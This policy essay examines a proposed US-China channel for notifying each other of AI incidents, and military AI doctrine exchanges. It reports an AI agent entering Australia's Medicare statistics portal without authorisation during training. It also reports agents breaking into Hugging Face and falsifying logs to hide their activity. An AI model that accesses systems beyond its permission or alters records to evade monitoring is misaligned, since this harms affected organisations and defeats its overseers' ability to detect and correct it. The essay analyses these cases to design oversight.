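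Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had also reached an understanding about military AI. He first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke only of "major" military actions and operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version would allow software to make many smaller decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how it would work. Even if both governments keep to the agreement, it would not give officers a place in the incident channel, because it concerns how their forces use AI.

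The armed forces would still need to see some of the warnings. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's control system, Chinese officers might suspect preparation for an attack, and a notice that stayed with trade officials would not reassure them. Russia's foreign ministry did not pass on Norway's warning about its 1995 research rocket launch, and a trade ministry could make the same mistake.

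Placing the channel under the trade talks has some advantages. Bessent and He already meet often, and a quarrel over Taiwan or naval patrols, which has led Beijing to suspend military talks before, might not stop their work, though a trade dispute could. The US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again on 16 November, and China's Commerce Ministry, which announced the AI dialogue, threatened countermeasures. The trade truce between the two countries lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it collapsed, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue along with the trade talks. A pair of duty offices with their own written agreement would be less exposed to this risk, although either government could still choose not to respond.

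### What should count as an incident

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical damage or economic loss, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In September, the United States proposed alerts about incidents that count as national security threats, a high threshold that leaves much to the sender's judgement.

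The same event can meet one of these thresholds but not another. OpenAI has said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If this had happened to a Chinese health service, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice, because the access was unauthorised. Chan's probably would not have, because there was no known serious harm. Under the American proposal, officials would first have had to decide whether the health statistics were a matter of national security.

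Triolo's trigger is more useful for preventing misreadings because someone who finds an intruder in a government computer may suspect an attack before there is any harm to measure. However, officials might have to report many small intrusions. They could limit this by listing the most important systems, such as government networks, hospitals and power grids, and requiring a notice only when an agent enters one of them without permission.

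A government that attacks on purpose will not report itself, so the channel could only help with deliberate attacks by criminals or other private groups. In those cases, the government sending the notice might know less than the victim. Sisson says information about the most serious incidents, including any that affect nuclear command and control, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

A fixed list of incidents that must be reported would help, because officials who have to judge each case may report very few. The American risk reduction centre has handled few cyber notices, possibly for that reason.

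### The channel beside the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The centres work because the two governments settled most questions before they exchanged the first message. The AI channel has the same basic purpose, but its equivalent arrangements were not public by mid-November.

| Element | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | AI incident channel, as publicly described | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|---|
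| Defined trigger | Events listed in agreements, such as a missile launch | Serious incidents, with no definition | A list of events and protected systems |
| Fixed format | Agreed contents for each type of notice | None published | A short first notice, with a fuller report later |
| Duty staff | Officers on duty at all hours | None announced | Technical staff and translators in both capitals |
| Regular tests | A test message every two hours | None announced | Frequent tests, because real notices could be months apart |
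| Onward distribution | Staff translate the notice and pass it to the agencies concerned | No procedure published | A list that includes cyber defenders, the victim and the armed forces |

Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would need to be on duty at night, because midday in Beijing is the middle of the night in Washington. If the only contacts were Bessent and He, a warning would have to wait until one of them was available and willing to talk.

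Missile launches are an imperfect precedent because they are planned, so a government can announce one a day ahead. It could not give such notice of an AI agent escaping its test environment. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is a closer precedent. It created a duty to report but no office to carry it out. The AI channel would be in roughly the same position if the governments agreed on what triggers a report but put off staffing the channel.

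A format for reporting unplanned events has to allow for missing facts. The first notice could state when the agent entered, which system it reached, whether it was still active and what the company had done to stop it. An explanation of the cause could come later, much as the US Navy sends a detailed report after its first message about an incident at sea.

The officials who receive the notice should be able to check some of it. If it includes times and network addresses, the victim's technicians can compare them with their server logs, as a missile-warning crew checks a launch notice against sensor data. But logs are less reliable than radar because AI agents may falsify them. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The sender of a notice may therefore pass on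 wrong information in good faith, so the sender should specify in the first notice which facts the company has confirmed.

### Twelve weeks in an Australian portal

The Medicare case shows how much time such a procedure could save. The agent entered the portal on 18 June 2026, during what OpenAI called an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI learned of the entry in August, 44 to 74 days later. The Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the entry and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it.

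| Stage | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---:|---|
| From the agent's entry to OpenAI's discovery | 44 to 74 days | Better monitoring by the company or the portal's operators |
| From OpenAI's discovery to Canberra learning of it | 10 to 40 days | A duty to report to Washington, then a government channel |

Suppose American law had required OpenAI to report the incident to a government office within 24 hours of discovering it, and something like the risk reduction centres had linked Washington and Canberra. A duty officer in Washington would have checked that the report met the agreed threshold and put the time, the affected system and the agent's status into the standard format. An Australian officer would have acknowledged the notice and forwarded it to the health department and the country's cyber defenders. Because the rules required a notice, nobody would have had to ask a minister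 whether to send it.

Even if the two governments had taken another day over this, Canberra would have known within two days of OpenAI's discovery. That would have cut the total delay from 84 days to between 46 and 76. The channel could only have shortened the time between Washington learning of the entry and Canberra learning of it. If OpenAI had told Australia directly and Washington had not known earlier, the channel would have made no difference.

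The longest part of the delay came before the company knew about the incident. To shorten it, governments would have to require developers to monitor what their agents do online during training and keep records that the agents cannot alter. A deadline that starts only when a company discovers an incident would not shorten this part of the delay, and could discourage companies from looking hard for incidents.

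A channel could help with the first stage if the victim noticed the intruder and asked about it. If Chinese technicians had found an unknown agent in a health ministry computer in June, Beijing could have sent the agent's network address to Washington, which could have asked the main American developers whether the agent was theirs. Similarly, under the DMA Agreement, when a pilot who suspects a ship is using a laser calls the ship, its crew has to investigate. The AI channel should therefore carry questions as well as notices. However, a government that asks a question also shows its rival what it can detect.

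Australia is also an American ally, so its officials had little reason to suspect an attack by the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised a more dangerous case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He wrote that if AI agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

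### When a private company has the facts

The Soviet government knew about its missile launches in advance because its own forces carried them out. The US government may not know that an American company's AI agent has broken into a computer system until the company reports it. Triolo therefore argues that the US and a rival government would each need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to notify each other.

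Critics can fairly object that a channel without such systems would carry few reports. A company may fear that reporting an incident will lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a suspension of its training work. It may also want to finish its own investigation first, which could take weeks. OpenAI eventually disclosed the Australian case, but the delay shows why a warning system should not depend on companies choosing when to report.

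Governments already collect information from private industry for arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they require chemical companies to declare certain activities, which the governments then report to an international body. Those declarations cover known chemicals and plants, which are much easier to list than the ways software can go wrong. Still, the convention shows that governments can report to each other about privately owned industry, as long as national law applies to the companies.

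Reporting duties would also miss some incidents. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download may be unable to see how people use it. A criminal group running such a model on its own computers would not report an accident, and the victim might find out before either government did.

### What a report gives away

If Washington notified Beijing that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese computer, it would also reveal that an American model could do so and that the developer's safeguards had failed. Washington restricts chip sales to China to keep its lead in AI and has accused Chinese groups of copying American models, so it has reason to limit what it reveals. Beijing would have the same concern about admitting a weakness in a Chinese system.

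Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that leaves out sensitive details. This would be enough for a basic warning, because the victim needs to know which system the agent entered and whether it is still there, but not the model's code or training methods. Deciding whether to explain how the agent got in is harder. The explanation would give a rival a working method of attack, but without it the victim may be unable to fix the flaw, and another intruder could use it. The two sides could agree to identify the faulty software and leave out how the agent exploited it.

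Triolo thinks that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A confidentiality rule like the one at the risk reduction centres would make it easier for a government to admit an AI accident, but companies and the public in both countries might then learn less about incidents that affected them.

### Warnings that a rival may not believe

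Beijing could also mistake an accurate warning for a lie. A government that wanted to explore a rival's power grid could use an AI agent and then claim the agent was an escaped experiment, hoping to delay the response. If Chinese officials suspect this, an honest American notice might increase their alarm, because it would confirm that an American system was inside the grid.

A notice can commit its sender to actions that the other side can observe, such as shutting the agent down by a stated time and blocking the addresses it used, though it cannot prove what the sender intended. If the activity stops, the sender's explanation becomes more believable, but a spy could also withdraw. If the activity continues, the notice no longer works as cover after a few hours. The agreement should allow the receiving side to disconnect or disable the agent at once, so that a false notice does not give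 the agent more time inside the network.

Chinese officials would have more reason to believe a warning that reached them before they found the intruder, because a government trying to hide an operation would gain little by announcing it early. After 84 days of silence, the same explanation would look like an excuse prepared in case someone noticed. A domestic reporting duty would therefore make warnings more credible as well as faster.

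Small, routine notices might help each side's staff learn how reliable the other's reports are. The line to Moscow had carried such notices for years by September 2001. An AI channel used only for catastrophes would have no such record, and its first message would arrive when officials were least willing to trust it.

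## Proposals to exchange military AI doctrine and testing practice

A warning about a failed AI system is easier to judge if the officer who receives it already knows how the other side normally uses and tests such systems. Rival armed forces could share much of this without describing any particular weapon. They could explain when a person has to approve an attack, how they test software before units receive it, which officials can authorise a new weapon, and what crews do when a system fails. For example, if China told American officers that only a fleet headquarters could order an armed drone to fire, they would have less reason to treat an unexpected turn by the drone as an attack, and China would not have revealed the drone's range or sensors.

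### Who proposes these exchanges

In their 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggest direct talks between militaries, in which a government about to send an autonomous vessel into a contested area could explain how the vessel would behave and take questions. They prefer private talks because officers can address one audience and feel less pressure to look strong. They also want governments to publish how they test military AI, without technical details, and to agree on common testing standards. They worry that a military that believes its rivals are rushing AI into service may cut its own tests short.

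Puscas proposed regular military talks on doctrine and rules of engagement, the orders governing when troops may use force. Officers would work through scenarios in which autonomous weapons might cause escalation, then report the results to their own forces. In May 2024 she asked officials from a range of countries to score this and other measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for political acceptability and expected benefit.

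| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Sharing good practice in AI testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publishing how a state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| A new UN expert group on such measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Military talks scored well on both counts, perhaps because they don't commit anyone to further steps. But the survey was small and anonymous, so it cannot show whether the US or Chinese government would agree to such talks.

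Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the proceedings of a workshop on the subject held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. They suggest that governments share their testing methods and publish their procedures for buying and approving AI systems. A more cautious government could publish only its minimum performance standards. It would reveal even less if it just named the officials who approve worrying capabilities, or listed the capabilities that need their approval.

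None of these three proposals presents the 1990 Vienna seminar as its model. Horowitz and Scharre draw on the hotline, INCSEA and the Helsinki measures. They also compare civilian research on AI safety with the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, a joint US–Soviet space flight. Puscas mentions the Vienna Document 1990 for its inspections and yearly exchanges of information. The workshop's precedents include exercise observers and data on troop movements. Miotto's proposal comes closer, since it draws on the 2011 version of the Vienna Document, which includes doctrine seminars. The proposals therefore resemble the 1990 seminar mostly in format, and the case for AI talks does not rest on anything the seminar achieved.

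### What the two governments have already published

The main American text is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and substantially revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before units receive them. Some defensive systems, such as those protecting ships and bases, are exempt if a person supervises them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues think the directive makes progress in clarifying who approves what.

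The 2023 text may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. It is unclear whether the update is finished. A Chinese officer relying on the 2023 text could therefore be studying an outdated policy, which is one reason to hold regular meetings as well as exchange documents.

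China's December 2021 position paper on military AI is more general. It calls on governments to keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, improve the reliability of AI, and train operators. It sets out principles for all countries and does not describe how the Chinese military approves or tests a weapon. American delegates could reasonably ask China to describe those procedures.

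The two governments also use "autonomous weapon" differently. Under the American directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described the lethal autonomous weapons it wanted the talks to cover much more narrowly. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order meets the American definition but not the Chinese one. An American who did not know this would not understand what a Chinese promise not to use such weapons covered. Americans also disagree among themselves about the definition, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

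### Unofficial talks on shared terms

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a series of unofficial expert talks on AI and security in 2019. One project was a glossary of AI terms, meant to show where Americans and Chinese used the same word for different things.

Horowitz and Scharre consider such talks low in risk but limited in benefit, because the participants cannot commit their governments. They add that some participants may later enter government and take what they learned with them. The glossary is a modest result. It gives official negotiators a starting point, but there is no clear public sign that either military has adopted its definitions.

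Participants in Puscas's workshop noted that states developed confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. Rules about visible behaviour can also work without common definitions, but doctrine talks depend more on shared terms because they consist almost entirely of words. On cyber security, OSCE states agreed in 2013 to exchange lists of their national terms and to aim for a common glossary later. The United States and China could do the same for military AI without first agreeing on a single definition.

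### A sample agenda

The four headings of the 1990 seminar could also organise a meeting on AI.

| 1990 heading | Question for an AI meeting | What a rival could check | What a rival could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | When must a person approve an attack, and who can waive the rule? | Whether the answer fits published policy | Whether anyone approved a particular attack |
| Force posture | Which units have autonomous weapons, and who commands them? | New commands and visible craft | What software the craft use |
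| Exercises and training | How do forces test systems and prepare for failures? | How craft behave in front of observers | Private test results, or behaviour in other conditions |
| Military budgets | How much do they spend on testing? | Published figures and new test sites | Secret spending, or how thorough the tests are |

Delegates discussing doctrine would need to ask about more than the approval rule. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had first identified the aircraft as military. According to Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged it to be civilian but kept this to himself because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement. People made the decision to fire, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner. Delegates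 could also ask how each side trains its officers to challenge a system they think is wrong.

The force posture item could start with the American plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in the autumn of 2026. According to Kommersant, the command is to develop autonomous and robotic capabilities for all the services and should be fully working in October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the team setting it up issued a memo with near-term deadlines in early December. Chinese analysts will be able to follow the command's growth, much as NATO analysts followed Soviet divisions. A tank division's equipment showed roughly what it could do, but the size of this command will not show how much its weapons are allowed to do without a human order.

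Exercises offer the best chance to check whether a system behaves as promised. A navy could cut the link to one of its uncrewed vessels in front of foreign observers to show whether it stops. The host could still choose easy conditions or load software made for the demonstration. A demonstration would be good evidence that the vessel can stop safely, but not that it would do so in unfamiliar conditions.

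The Pentagon could also describe some of its routine testing rules in such an exchange, because they are already public. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 covers software written with the help of AI. A person must approve any AI-generated change to code that affects safety or security, and teams must record the models and main datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules cover how programmers write software, so a rival would still want to know how the Pentagon tests a finished weapon.

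Delegates could partly support their claims about testing with budget figures. Horowitz and Scharre think public statements about the importance of testing are more credible when a government also invests heavily in testing institutions. States have been able to report their military spending to the UN since 1981, but a total for the armed forces would not show how much they spent on testing AI. Each side would have to ask the other for a separate figure and take most of it on trust.

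The delegations should also include engineers. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues warn that policymakers may not know what AI systems exist in their own countries, and so could unintentionally give a rival false assurances.

### Doctrine that misleads

A government can write its public doctrine to reassure a rival while planning something else, and a recent American example shows how far the two can differ. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that completely autonomous systems may become necessary. But a Pentagon official said that a human was "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions.

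The doctrine and the official's account can be reconciled, because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing current practice. Still, a Chinese officer who heard only the official would have been much more reassured than one who also knew the doctrine.

Supporters of an exchange can reply that it would let the Chinese officer ask about the difference. The revised doctrine is not classified, so American delegates might be able to discuss it. Horowitz and Scharre add that a government whose conduct plainly contradicts its principles loses credibility and may weaken the principle for everyone else. That harm occurs only if others find out about the conduct. In 1990 NATO officers could check Warsaw Pact doctrine against thousands of tanks, but military AI has far fewer features that outsiders can observe. The meetings would therefore help delegates work out what to ask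 more than they would help them judge whose statements to believe.

Governments may also give false information by mistake. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, they are supposed to report on their laboratories and research, but Puscas found that they do so rarely and inconsistently. Some of their mistakes come from lack of time or poor coordination between agencies. A country may also report no major change despite big advances in its biotechnology industry, and the reporting forms risk falling behind the science. Military AI changes at least as fast, so an exchange would need to allow corrections, and delegates should ask again about a wrong answer before calling it deception.

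### What test results give away

An army that reported how often its software mistook a bus for a tank would show its enemies how to fool it. The usual reply is to share the testing procedure but keep the results secret. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with how the United States encourages other countries to carry out strict legal reviews of new weapons but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons.

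Disclosing procedures can also reveal weaknesses. If a navy announces that its drones fly home when they lose their link, a rival learns that jamming will remove them from an area. The navy could instead say only that every drone has a tested response to a lost link, but that wouldn't help a foreign captain interpret what a drone is doing. Governments would have to decide case by case whether being understood is worth revealing a weakness, and they will probably share more about unarmed patrol craft than about weapons they expect to use in a war.

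Secrecy also lets rivals exaggerate. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues note that outsiders often struggle to verify what developers publish about an AI model's abilities and limits, and that adversaries may have reasons to overstate or understate them. They recommend supporting these publications with joint exercises in which both sides look for faults. Rival militaries are unlikely to allow this for weapons but might try it on a civilian model that neither considers secret. The testing comparison that Washington and Beijing have discussed for new AI models could be a place to start.

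### Whether safety methods help a rival's weapons

Horowitz and Scharre take seriously the third objection, that China might field better weapons if the United States taught it to test military AI well. They suggest sharing only an outline of the testing process. They accept that some risk would remain, and that a government has to decide whether it would rather face an unreliable enemy system or an effective one.

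Shoker, Reddie and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that safety research is separate from performance research, so governments can cooperate on the first while holding back the second. This works fairly well for a chatbot, since teaching a model to refuse questions about bombs does not make it better at physics. It is less convincing for a weapon, because a missile that recognises its target more reliably is both less likely to hit a hospital and more likely to hit the ship it was aimed at. Horowitz and Scharre themselves describe good testing as part of building superior forces.

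Whether a government should share its safety methods depends on which ones. Advice on how to stop a vessel that has left its patrol area, or how to keep its weapons locked after a fault, mainly prevents accidents. Methods for testing target recognition in smoke or under jamming would help a rival much more in battle. A first exchange could cover stopping vessels and locking weapons but leave out target recognition. Even this advice will sometimes help a rival militarily, since a navy that trusts its vessels to stop may feel freer to send out more of them.
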